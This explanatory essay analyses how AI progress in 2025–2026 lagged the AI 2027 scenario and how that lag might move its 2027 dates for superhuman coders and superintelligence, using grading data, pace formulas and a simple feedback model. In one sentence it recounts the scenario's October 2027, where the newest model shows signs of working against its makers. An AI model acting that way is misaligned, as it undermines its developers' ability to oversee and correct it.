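# How early delays in the AI 2027 scenario affect its dates for superhuman coders and superintelligence

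## Which dates did AI 2027 give, and what do they mean?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) is a month-by-month story of how artificial intelligence might come to surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading American AI company in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. The earlier chapters also contain many smaller, measurable predictions. Most of those for 2025 and the first half of 2026 came true, but late. Whether these delays should push the two 2027 dates back by the same few months, by more, or hardly at all depends partly on what those dates were meant to represent.

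Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that work began in early 2024. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

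AI 2027 is a scenario, not a probability forecast. It follows one path and gives a month for each event, whereas a forecast spreads probability over all the possible dates. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole scenario will come true, even if the writer chooses the most likely event at every step. That method also leaves out surprises. Lifland's example on AXRP was a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who went month by month would never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63%. The authors tried to correct for this by including some surprising events, and Lifland later thought they had probably included too few.

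A single missed detail is therefore weak evidence against the authors' views. A delay across many measures matters more, because Lifland also said they had tried to depict roughly what they thought most likely on the most important points, including the overall timing.

### The sequence in the story

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain stands in for whichever American AI firm is ahead. In mid-2025 the first AI agents reach the public and bungle many of their tasks. Late that year OpenBrain is building the largest datacenters in the world, and it trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 this help lets OpenBrain make as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. By January 2027 the latest version of Agent-1 can make this progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, and its successor,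 Agent-2, makes it three times as fast.

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder, Agent-3, arrives in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is just one part of research. Experiments take time to run, and someone has to choose which ones get computing power. As AI acquires those other skills, the multiplier rises to 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. In October, after signs that the newest model is working against its makers, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down, and the scenario splits into two endings. The December 2027 date for superintelligence comes from the ending in which the committee votes to keep racing.

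These factors all multiply software research output, the rate at which a company finds better ways to turn computing power into capable AI. AI progress as a whole speeds up less, because better algorithms supply only about half of normal progress. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which OpenBrain's AI cannot speed up in the same way. When the factor reaches 10 in June 2027, total progress is about five times as fast as normal.

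AI 2027 came with several technical supplements. One of these, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute after that, then estimates when the later milestones would follow. The table lists these estimates beside the dates in the story.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median estimate | 80% range | Uplift to software research output |
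|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | (assumed) | (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 |

The story and its supplement differ slightly. The superhuman coder's uplift is 5 in the supplement and 4 in the story, and the story has superintelligence four months before the supplement's median. The AI Futures Project's page of supplements also gives 2028 for superintelligence. Lifland explained to AXRP that the work on these forecasts came late and that moving the story's dates would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The forecasts' ranges matter more than these mismatches. Even with the coder's date fixed, the authors' 80% range for superintelligence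 ran from three months after that date to some time in the next century.

### What each milestone means

Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company has a superhuman coder (SC) when it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. These agents must complete coding tasks, on average, thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The SC does not have to decide which experiments are worth doing, but the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does. The SAR must match the best human researcher at the whole job and meet the same requirements for speed and number. In the authors' later wording, the SAR is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

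Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly defined "much better" as exceeding the best human professional in each field by twice the gap between that person and the median professional. The superintelligent AI researcher in the table meets a similar standard, but only in AI research.

Since December 2025 the authors have used two more milestones, the automated coder (AC) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AC as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. TED-AI equals or surpasses the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work, and the authors now use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean TED-AI.

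These changes make it easy to compare medians for different milestones by mistake. In April 2025, for example, Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder (SC) and 2031 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The switch from SC to AC can also hide a change in a forecast. The authors' comment under the same post describes AC as the somewhat weaker milestone, so it should normally arrive first. A forecaster who named 2030 for SC in 2025 and 2030 for AC in 2026 would therefore have moved towards expecting slower progress, even though the date stayed the same.

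### Mode, median and percentile

One also has to know which statistic it is. Take an imaginary forecaster who holds the following beliefs about the arrival of some AI milestone:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 25% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| After 2030 | 35%, thinly spread over many years | 100% |

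The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here in 2029. Percentiles generalise the median. The end of 2027 is this forecaster's 30th percentile because 30% of the probability lies at or before it. The mode and the median differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone cannot arrive before today but might take decades. So the forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still see a 70% chance that the milestone will come after 2027.

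In Lifland and Jurkovic, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. The range extends four years before the median and more than twenty years after it.

### What the authors believed in April 2025

*AI 2027* reported that its authors' medians for the superhuman coder fell between 2028 and 2030, and that their modes were 2027 or 2028. When a critic, in *Comments on AI 2027*, called the title odd for a group whose medians all fell later, Lifland replied that every author's mode was roughly 2027 and that each gave at least about a 20% probability to a superhuman coder by then. Kokotajlo was the most bullish, with a probability of nearly 50% and a median of early 2028. The critic had also cited a median of 2033, which came from outside forecasters who contributed to a supplement but did not help write the scenario.

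Alexander wrote much the same on publication day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events move faster than in about 80% of the futures the team considered. Its dates therefore fall at the 20th percentile of arrival dates. This agrees with Lifland's figure of at least 20%, though Kokotajlo put the odds of meeting those dates much closer to even.

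AI 2027 kept its 2027 date because that had been Kokotajlo's median when the project began. Lifland explained in *Comments on AI 2027* that, once the median moved, changing the story would have taken a lot of work on a project already more than a year old, and 2027 seemed about as defensible as 2028 anyway. Lifland granted that the group might lose credibility if 2027 passed without a superhuman coder, and that perhaps they should have lengthened the story. Each author thought it more likely than not that the superhuman coder would come after 2027, so they expected some slippage from the March date. Progress could therefore run a few months behind the story and still be ahead of their medians.

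### How press reports overstated the change

News coverage missed the distinction when the authors revised their forecasts at the end of 2025. In its January 2026 post, the AI Futures Project complained of errors in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and other outlets. Some articles implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, or with the output of a new forecasting model with every parameter set to its median value. Some also attributed the default forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's more conservative parameters.

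The first comparison overstates the change in Kokotajlo's forecast by about a year, because it switches from a mode to a median. His median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. That is about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year, which is the convention in the post. Measured from the old mode of 2027, the change looks like nearly three and a half years.

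The authors are partly to blame, and they admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They had already added a note to the scenario's foreword in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was the mode. Even with the correction, the revision was large. It added two and a half years to the forecast within nine months, far more than the few months by which events were then trailing the scenario.

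### Research feedback and the question of the lag

The scenario's dates get closer together towards the end of 2027 because better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces still better AI sooner. For example, *AI 2027* estimates that human researchers working without AI would need about 42 months to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It assumes that AI raises the pace of this work to 5 times the human rate at the start of the step and 25 times at the end. With the pace rising exponentially between those values, the step takes about four months.

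For 2025 and 2026, the chapters that events have so far been able to test, AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Feedback, meaning AI's contribution to AI research, plays only a modest part in those years. From 2027 onwards, AI 2027 bends the trends upwards to account for feedback, and it warns that its uncertainty grows substantially at that point. It says the developments of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. The early delays are therefore evidence mainly about the straight-line trends, while the date of superintelligence depends mostly on feedback.

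Suppose the world reaches AI 2027's late-2026 stage four months late. If progress then runs at the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder arrives in July 2027 and superintelligence in April 2028, each four months later than in the scenario. If progress instead continues at a constant fraction of that pace, the delay grows with each later milestone. If AI is by then helping researchers more than AI 2027 assumes for that stage, the delay could shrink or disappear before the later milestones arrive.

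## How far behind the scenario did 2025 and 2026 run?

By the authors' own scoring, AI progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed from April to December 2025, and at about 75% from April 2025 to August 2026. At a constant 65%, the world would be about three months behind the scenario at the end of 2025. At a constant 75%, it would be about four months behind in August 2026. Individual measures varied widely. AI companies' revenue got ahead of the scenario, while the authors' estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research fell far behind it.

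### From a missed target to a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first scores on 12 February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), using data up to the end of 2025. For each measurable prediction they estimated a "pace of progress": 1 if reality kept up with the scenario, 2 if it moved twice as fast, 0.5 if it moved half as fast. Their post gives no formula, but for a measure that climbs steadily from a known starting point the definition comes down to a ratio:

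pace = actual gain ÷ the scenario's gain over the same period

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real Python projects, progress ran at about a fifth of the scenario's speed. The starting point was a best score of 72%, and AI 2027 had agents reaching 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 percentage points. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the scenario's gain.

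That number depends heavily on the date of measurement. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the best score had reached 80.9% by the end of 2025. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario predicted a rise of 13 points in five months, or 2.6 a month. The score actually rose 8.9 points in nine months, or about one a month. That is 0.38 times the predicted pace, twice the earlier figure, even though the benchmark and the prediction are the same.

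Another way to measure the pace is to divide the months the scenario took to reach some level by the months it took in reality. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI did so in October. Counting to the end of June, the scenario took just under three months and OpenAI took about six, so the real pace was a little under half the scenario's. Lifland later mentioned, in a discussion on Steve Newman's blog Second Thoughts, that he and his coauthors had scored it at 0.44.

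### Why the averaging method matters

The February grading covered 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category and then across categories, so that compute counted once rather than seven times. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians, and they rounded it to "roughly 65%". Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

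The compute predictions can raise the mean enough to obscure much slower progress elsewhere. If all seven had scored exactly 1, the other eight would have to average only 0.53 for the mean of the 15 to be 0.75. A reader who saw only the 75% would think progress was moderately slow across the board, when in this example compute was on schedule and everything else averaged about half speed.

The authors preferred the category average because compute is an input. Most of their uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive is about how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track capability directly. That reasoning seems right, but the method gives a category with one shaky estimate as much weight as a category with seven fairly solid predictions. The shakiest estimate in the set, the uplift to software research output, also had the lowest category score.

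### The scores by category

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 (mid-2025, by the ratio above) |
| 80% time horizon | A path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
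| Computing power | Steep growth | Mostly as depicted | Mostly on pace |
| Uplift to software research output | Rising through 2025 | Ended 2025 near the scenario's starting level | 0.17 |

SWE-bench Verified looks like an outlier among benchmarks. AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people before most of 2025's results were in, and Epoch AI later compared them with the outcomes. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year, 88%, was also too high. But the median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks. They were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62% against 82%). Epoch AI also found that the models it had tested on SWE-bench Verified had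 together solved only 87% of the problems. A target of 85% for a single system was therefore close to the top of what the benchmark could measure, and missing it is weak evidence that AI was getting better at coding more slowly than AI 2027 predicted.

A broader measure of coding ability is the time horizon. The research group METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and finding the task length at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, here 80%. To represent the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a central curve from the simulations in their April 2025 forecasting model that had a superhuman coder in March 2027. METR's measurements rose at 1.04 times the pace of that curve. The graph they had originally shared contained an error and showed a faster-climbing curve, against which the measurements rose at only 0.66 times the pace. They said their newer model would have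 given a value between the two.

The corrected curve is the fairer test of what the model implied, and time horizons were not behind it at the end of 2025. But progress was a third slower than the published graph showed.

In the February grading, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and its valuation was well behind, and the two averaged 0.80. The survey's forecasters underestimated revenue by far more than the scenario did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual total was $30.4 billion.

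Compute kept pace with the scenario, except perhaps in the size of the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They were very unsure of this because companies disclose little about training.

### Why uplift scored so low

The pace for uplift was only 0.17 mostly because the authors revised their estimate of its starting level. They did not believe that AI's contribution to AI research had hardly grown.

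The AI Futures Project had no good measurement of how much AI was helping researchers when it wrote AI 2027. METR then ran a randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools with open-source developers, who took longer on tasks when they could use AI. In response, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In replies to readers of the grading, it said its estimate for late 2025 was now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

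To illustrate the effect on the score with invented numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 during 2025, and the authors now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. On their current estimates, the gain is 0.20 against a predicted 0.30, or 0.67 times the predicted pace. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, however, the gain is only 0.05, or 0.17 times the predicted pace.

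If uplift at the end of 2025 was roughly what the scenario had in April, reality was eight or nine months behind on this measure, far more than the average across all categories suggests. If uplift has since grown as fast as the authors expected, the lag has stayed about the same. If it were really growing at 0.17 times the scenario's pace, the lag would increase by about ten months every year. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the truth is much closer to the first case. But neither can observe uplift directly, and surveys of users are a poor substitute, since people may misjudge how much time AI saves them.

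### Predictions without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents that can book a trip or order food appeared but struggled to win users. Coding agents caught on quickly among programmers, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

AI 2027 overestimated the leading company's lead. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas its authors now put the gap between the top American companies at two months or less. One reader pointed out, and the authors agreed, that the leading company in the scenario also kept its best model to itself for months, while in reality the public seemed to get new coding models after about a month.

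### The August 2026 regrading

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again on 16 August 2026, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Actual progress was 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario's, depending on the measures and the averaging method, which is a lag of about one and a half to five months. Kokotajlo used 75% as a single figure.

Taken at face value, the two gradings imply that AI progress sped up relative to the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the world would have covered a little under six months of the scenario by the end of 2025. At 75%, it would have covered a little over twelve months by mid-August 2026. That would mean about six and a half months of the scenario took seven and a half months, which is nearly 90% of the scenario's pace for 2026 alone.

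But the August figure was calculated from a different set of predictions. The AI Futures Project dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench target, which had been badly missed. It also left out a prediction about the computing budget of the largest Chinese company, because it lacked data, and graded uplift separately for public models and models that companies use internally. Removing SWE-bench would have raised the average even if nothing had changed in the world, so the speed-up in 2026 was probably smaller than it appears.

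Uplift was still far below the other measures, for the same reason as before. The authors conceded that the low starting point did put the world behind schedule, but thought "pace" was an awkward word for this. Their biggest error was now in predicting public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it. AI still seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked another measure. The AI Digest forecasters also overestimated public attention. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

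The scenario's early 2026 chapter, on automating coding, held up well, but its mid-2026 chapter, in which China's leadership pools the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, did not. However, the scenario's estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months was close to the gap of about seven months that its authors found.

### How outsiders scored it

An earlier outside check, from October 2025, was more favorable to the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, late by "weeks, not months". For example, the scenario predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% four days later.

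Some of the gap between this verdict and Lifland and Kokotajlo's comes from the choice of scores. For SWE-bench Verified, the post used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82%, which the model achieved by making several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. Measured the same way, Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached about 80% in August, but Lifland and Kokotajlo used its score of 74.5%. One commenter argued that parallel attempts should not count and that, even if they did, scores had risen by two points a month when the scenario needed three. The commenter also objected that the OSWorld results came from a revised version of the test. The post's writer replied that one older model had scored higher on the revised version and another lower, so it was not clearly easier.

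Most of the remaining disagreement disappears when one compares the delay with the length of the forecast. AI 2027 came out in April, so if an August prediction came true a month late, it took five months instead of four, which is 0.8 times the scenario's pace. Being "weeks late" was a near miss for a four-month forecast, but the same pace sustained for two years would produce a lag of almost five months.

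Newman, a software entrepreneur, made the opposite criticism of the 65% figure. Newman considered uplift, which stood at 17%, the most important component of the forecast, and argued that the headline figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which have little direct connection with what AI can do in the real world.

Kokotajlo replied that the uplift score was low because the whole line had shifted down, and that its slope was similar to what the authors had expected. Kokotajlo also said that the leading companies' revenue, which he considered "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities", had by then overtaken the scenario. Newman accepted the correction about uplift and added it to the post, but was less impressed by the revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $60 billion a year, which Newman called crazily high for such a young technology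 but also crazily low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied.

Newman was right that uplift to AI research is the most important measure, given how much the scenario's later dates depend on research feedback. Revenue doesn't settle the question, because customers pay for many things besides help with AI research. Kokotajlo's answer shows that the 17% figure is not a speed, but it doesn't change the finding that uplift started most of a year late.

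### The end-of-2026 figures

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed the scenario's milestones for the end of the year. The leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. AI would multiply software research output by 1.9, and the 80% time horizon would be about three work weeks.

Revenue ran well ahead of the scenario. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, when OpenAI was the leader, to $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). Anthropic therefore passed the scenario's $55 billion at least five months early. On 31 October, its annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to a regulatory filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue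 as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Valuations are harder to compare, because published figures for the same company differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and they closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) gives $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares promised but not yet issued. On 3 December the price reached $118.855. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), put the company's value that day at $1.57 trillion, less than at the first close despite the higher price, so it must have counted fewer shares. With the share count behind the $1.75 trillion figure, the December price gives about $2.1 trillion.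 This figure is the better one to compare with the scenario, which started from OpenAI's valuation in a private funding round, because such valuations normally cover all shares.

The leading company was worth about $2.1 trillion, roughly 15% less than the scenario's $2.5 trillion. But in the Second Thoughts discussion, Lifland read the scenario as showing $1 trillion for April 2026 and $3 trillion for December. Steady exponential growth between those two values would pass $2.1 trillion in mid-September, which would put reality a little under three months behind. The result also depends on following whichever company leads, as the scenario does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, half the scenario's figure or less.

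The target for the time horizon is the hardest to use. It is three work weeks, or about 120 hours, at an 80% success rate. METR's headline figures usually refer to a 50% success rate, which gives a longer horizon for the same model. The score of 1.04 doesn't help much either, because it covers only the data up to the end of 2025. The AI 2027 team's two forecasting models also give different time horizons for the scenario. The newer model, with its settings adjusted by hand to reproduce the speed of AI 2027, has time horizons of about a year by the end of 2026. If that means a working year of about 2,000 hours, it is nearly seventeen times the older model's three weeks, so the same measurement could be on schedule by one model and far behind by the other.

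## How much does a given lag move the later dates?

The simplest way to project a lag forward is to assume that events will keep unfolding at the same fraction of AI 2027's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this in their February 2026 grading, where they measured the pace so far and expected the rest of the story to be "correspondingly faster or slower". A three-month lag at the end of 2025 would then grow to a year and a half by the end of the story. Other assumptions fit the early data about as well but leave the lag unchanged or shrink it.

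### Stretching the scenario

If the pace stays constant, each later date follows from one formula:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace

The lag is zero by definition in April 2025, when AI 2027 came out. The scenario's January 2027 is 21 months after that. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point takes 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, until December 2027, which is 11 months late. The scenario's end of 2027 is 33 months after the start. Reaching it takes 51 months, until June 2029, which is 18 months late. AI 2027's takeoff fills most of the year between those two points, so the AI Futures Project wrote in February that a constant 65% pace would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

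The table shows the same calculation for 0.75, which Kokotajlo used in August 2026, and for 0.60, which he gave as a more pessimistic alternative.

| Pace | Lag on 31 December 2025 | January 2027 becomes | March 2027 (superhuman coder) becomes | End of 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.3 months | August 2027 (7 months late) | October 2027 (8 months late) | December 2028 (11 months late) |
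| 0.65 | 3.2 months | December 2027 (11 months late) | March 2028 (12 months late) | June 2029 (18 months late) |
| 0.60 | 3.6 months | March 2028 (14 months late) | June 2028 (15 months late) | November 2029 (22 months late) |

At the end of 2025, the lags at paces of 0.75 and 0.60 differ by little more than a month, but by the end of the story they differ by 11 months. Each month of the scenario adds a third of a month to the lag at 0.75 and two thirds of a month at 0.60. The takeoff also gets longer, because the formula stretches every interval. A year in the scenario takes 16 months at 0.75 and 20 months at 0.60.

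The same pace gives different lags depending on where on the timeline the lag is measured. At a pace of 0.65, the world was about three months behind the scenario on 31 December 2025, but it would not reach the scenario's end-of-2025 stage until late May 2026, almost five months late. Someone who added only the three months to December 2027 would be assuming that the slow pace ended on 31 December 2025.

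The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* applied the same method to the automated coder and got slightly earlier results than the table: mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario itself reaches this milestone around the end of 2026, a few months before the superhuman coder of March 2027, which fits the automated coder's weaker definition. Kokotajlo gave the stretching method only a little weight, and it moved his automated coder forecast one month earlier. His three other extrapolation methods gave similar dates.

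A lag described as "33% slower" can give dates months apart, depending on whether the figure applies to time or speed. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, the post's writer reasoned that predictions due in four months had taken five, and called this 25% slower. At that rate, the developments of January 2027 would arrive in June 2027, and at "33% slower" they would arrive in August. Another commenter also used 33%, but concluded that two years would become three. The writer had added a third to the waiting time, which gives a pace of 0.75 times the scenario's, while the commenter had cut the speed by a third, which gives 0.67. For developments the scenario places at the end of 2027, the two readings of "33% slower" give dates more than five months apart.

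A single pace also assumes that everything in the scenario is delayed at the same rate. Eight months after that exchange, a reader who had tracked 53 claims from AI 2027 commented on the same post that events were happening out of order. Concerns about AI-enabled hacking, the labs' own security and government contracts were arriving early, while several of the capabilities that were supposed to cause them were late or hard to judge. The August average also included public attention to AI, which was far behind schedule but has little to do with how fast AI research goes. A pace used to forecast superintelligence should exclude it, which would make the pace somewhat higher.

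### Slower growth in computing power and staff

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect even the 65% pace to last without help from AI. They thought AI companies' training compute and research staff, which had been growing very quickly, would grow more slowly in later years. They adjusted for this with the simulation their group had introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They first set its parameters so that the takeoff happened at the stretched dates with no slowdown in compute or staff growth. When they restored the slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

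The adjustment adds roughly half a year to the beginning of the takeoff and a full year to the end, so the takeoff lasts about two years, compared with less than one in the scenario. The simulation leaves out the help AI might give in designing better chips, which the authors noted would shorten the takeoff.

The result was a scaled version of the scenario, which neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland held as a forecast. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was then 2029, later than the mid-2028 date in the adjusted range, but he expected superintelligence only about a year after full automation. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, and he expected takeoff to last about two years.

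### Four endings from the same lag

How far a lag moves the later dates depends heavily on what happens after it appears. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scenario requires 30 units of progress. The first 12 are made at 1.5 units a month, which takes eight months. By then AI is good enough to help with research, so the speed doubles to 3 units a month and the other 18 units take six months. The scenario finishes in month 14.

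In reality, the first 12 units go at a speed of 1 and take 12 months, so the point where AI should start to help arrives four months late.

| What happens next | Speed for the last 18 units | Finish | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed depends only on the capability reached | 3 | Month 18 | 4 months |
| Everything stays a third slower | 2 | Month 21 | 7 months |
| The help from AI never comes | 1 | Month 30 | 16 months |
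| The later speed is half again as high as in the scenario | 4.5 | Month 16 | 2 months |

An observer in month 12 would have the same record in all four cases. The stretching formula gives the second result, since the early pace was 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, and 14 ÷ 0.67 is 21. The formula assumes that the early pace continues, which is one of several possible assumptions, and its result here falls between the extremes.

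However fast the world went, it could save at most the six months that the scenario allowed for this stage, but there is no limit to how long the stage could take if AI provides little help. To finish on time, the world would have to do the last 18 units in two months, at three times the scenario's speed. The imbalance is greater in AI 2027, because only nine months separate its superhuman coder from superintelligence. If the coder arrived eight months late, as it would at a pace of 0.75, superintelligence could still come in December 2027 only if those nine months of progress took one.

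### Why feedback does not enlarge a lag by itself

People often expect a small early delay to grow when progress feeds on itself. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, its writer raised the worry that if the acceleration depends on reaching certain capabilities at certain times, "even small delays might compound", or the world might miss its chance entirely. The writer was not convinced that such effects would matter much. A commenter replied that poor accuracy so far did not mean that all the later predictions would be slow by the same factor.

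A little calculus settles part of this. Let y be the level of capability that AI has reached and t the date, and suppose that

dy/dt = a(t) · s(y)

Here a(t) stands for outside inputs, whatever follows the calendar regardless of how good AI is, such as datacenters already under construction. The other factor, s(y), stands for research feedback: how much AI at level y speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by s(y) and integrating from the start to a later level Y, reached at time T, gives

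∫ dy / s(y) = ∫ a(t) dt

The left side depends only on the level Y and is the total outside input needed to reach it, after allowing for AI's help along the way. The right side is the outside input supplied by time T.

Now suppose that an early setback costs the world a few months of progress. The lost input is about a(early) × the early lag. The world still needs the same total to reach Y, so it has to supply the missing amount at the end, when inputs arrive at the rate a(late). This takes

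late lag ≈ early lag × a(early) ÷ a(late)

The approximation is good as long as a(t) changes little within the lag, and it does not depend on feedback. If outside inputs are constant, the delayed world follows exactly the same curve as the scenario, shifted later by the length of the setback, so a four-month delay in 2025 is still a four-month delay at superintelligence, however fast progress becomes in between.

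The savings account comparison is misleading because it measures the loss in money at a fixed date. The equivalent here is the gap in capability, which grows even if reality stays exactly four months behind the scenario. That gap equals the lag multiplied by the current speed, so in the invented example it is 6 units when the scenario moves at 1.5 units a month and 12 units when it moves at 3. On a chart of capability against time, the scenario's curve would therefore seem to be pulling away from reality.

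So a threshold in capability cannot make a delay compound by itself, because reality crosses it four months late and gets the same benefit. Reality can miss a window only if something is tied to the calendar. Suppose that in month 10 of the invented example investors lose patience and the outside inputs fall by half, both in the scenario and in reality. The scenario has 18 units by then and does the remaining 12 at half speed, finishing in month 18. If reality loses its first four months to a setback and otherwise follows the same rules, it has only 9 units when the cut comes. It then takes four months to reach 12 units and another 12 months to do the rest, finishing in month 26. The four-month lag has become eight, which is what the formula gives for inputs that fall by half.

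A lag can also shrink. If outside inputs later drive progress twice as fast, the world makes up the missing progress in half the time, so a four-month lag becomes two months. Some setbacks may barely move the later dates. A company whose training run fails still owns the chips, and its new datacenters still open on schedule, so its next model may be about as good as it would have been without the failure.

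If capability is measured on a logarithmic scale, "rising inputs" means that the growth rate of inputs is increasing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that in the AI Futures Project's simulation, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Compute that quadruples every year therefore gives a constant a(t). If it only doubles every year, its contribution falls by half, even though companies may be adding more chips than ever before. This is why expecting slower growth led the AI Futures Project to move its range later, and to move the end of the takeoff further than the beginning.

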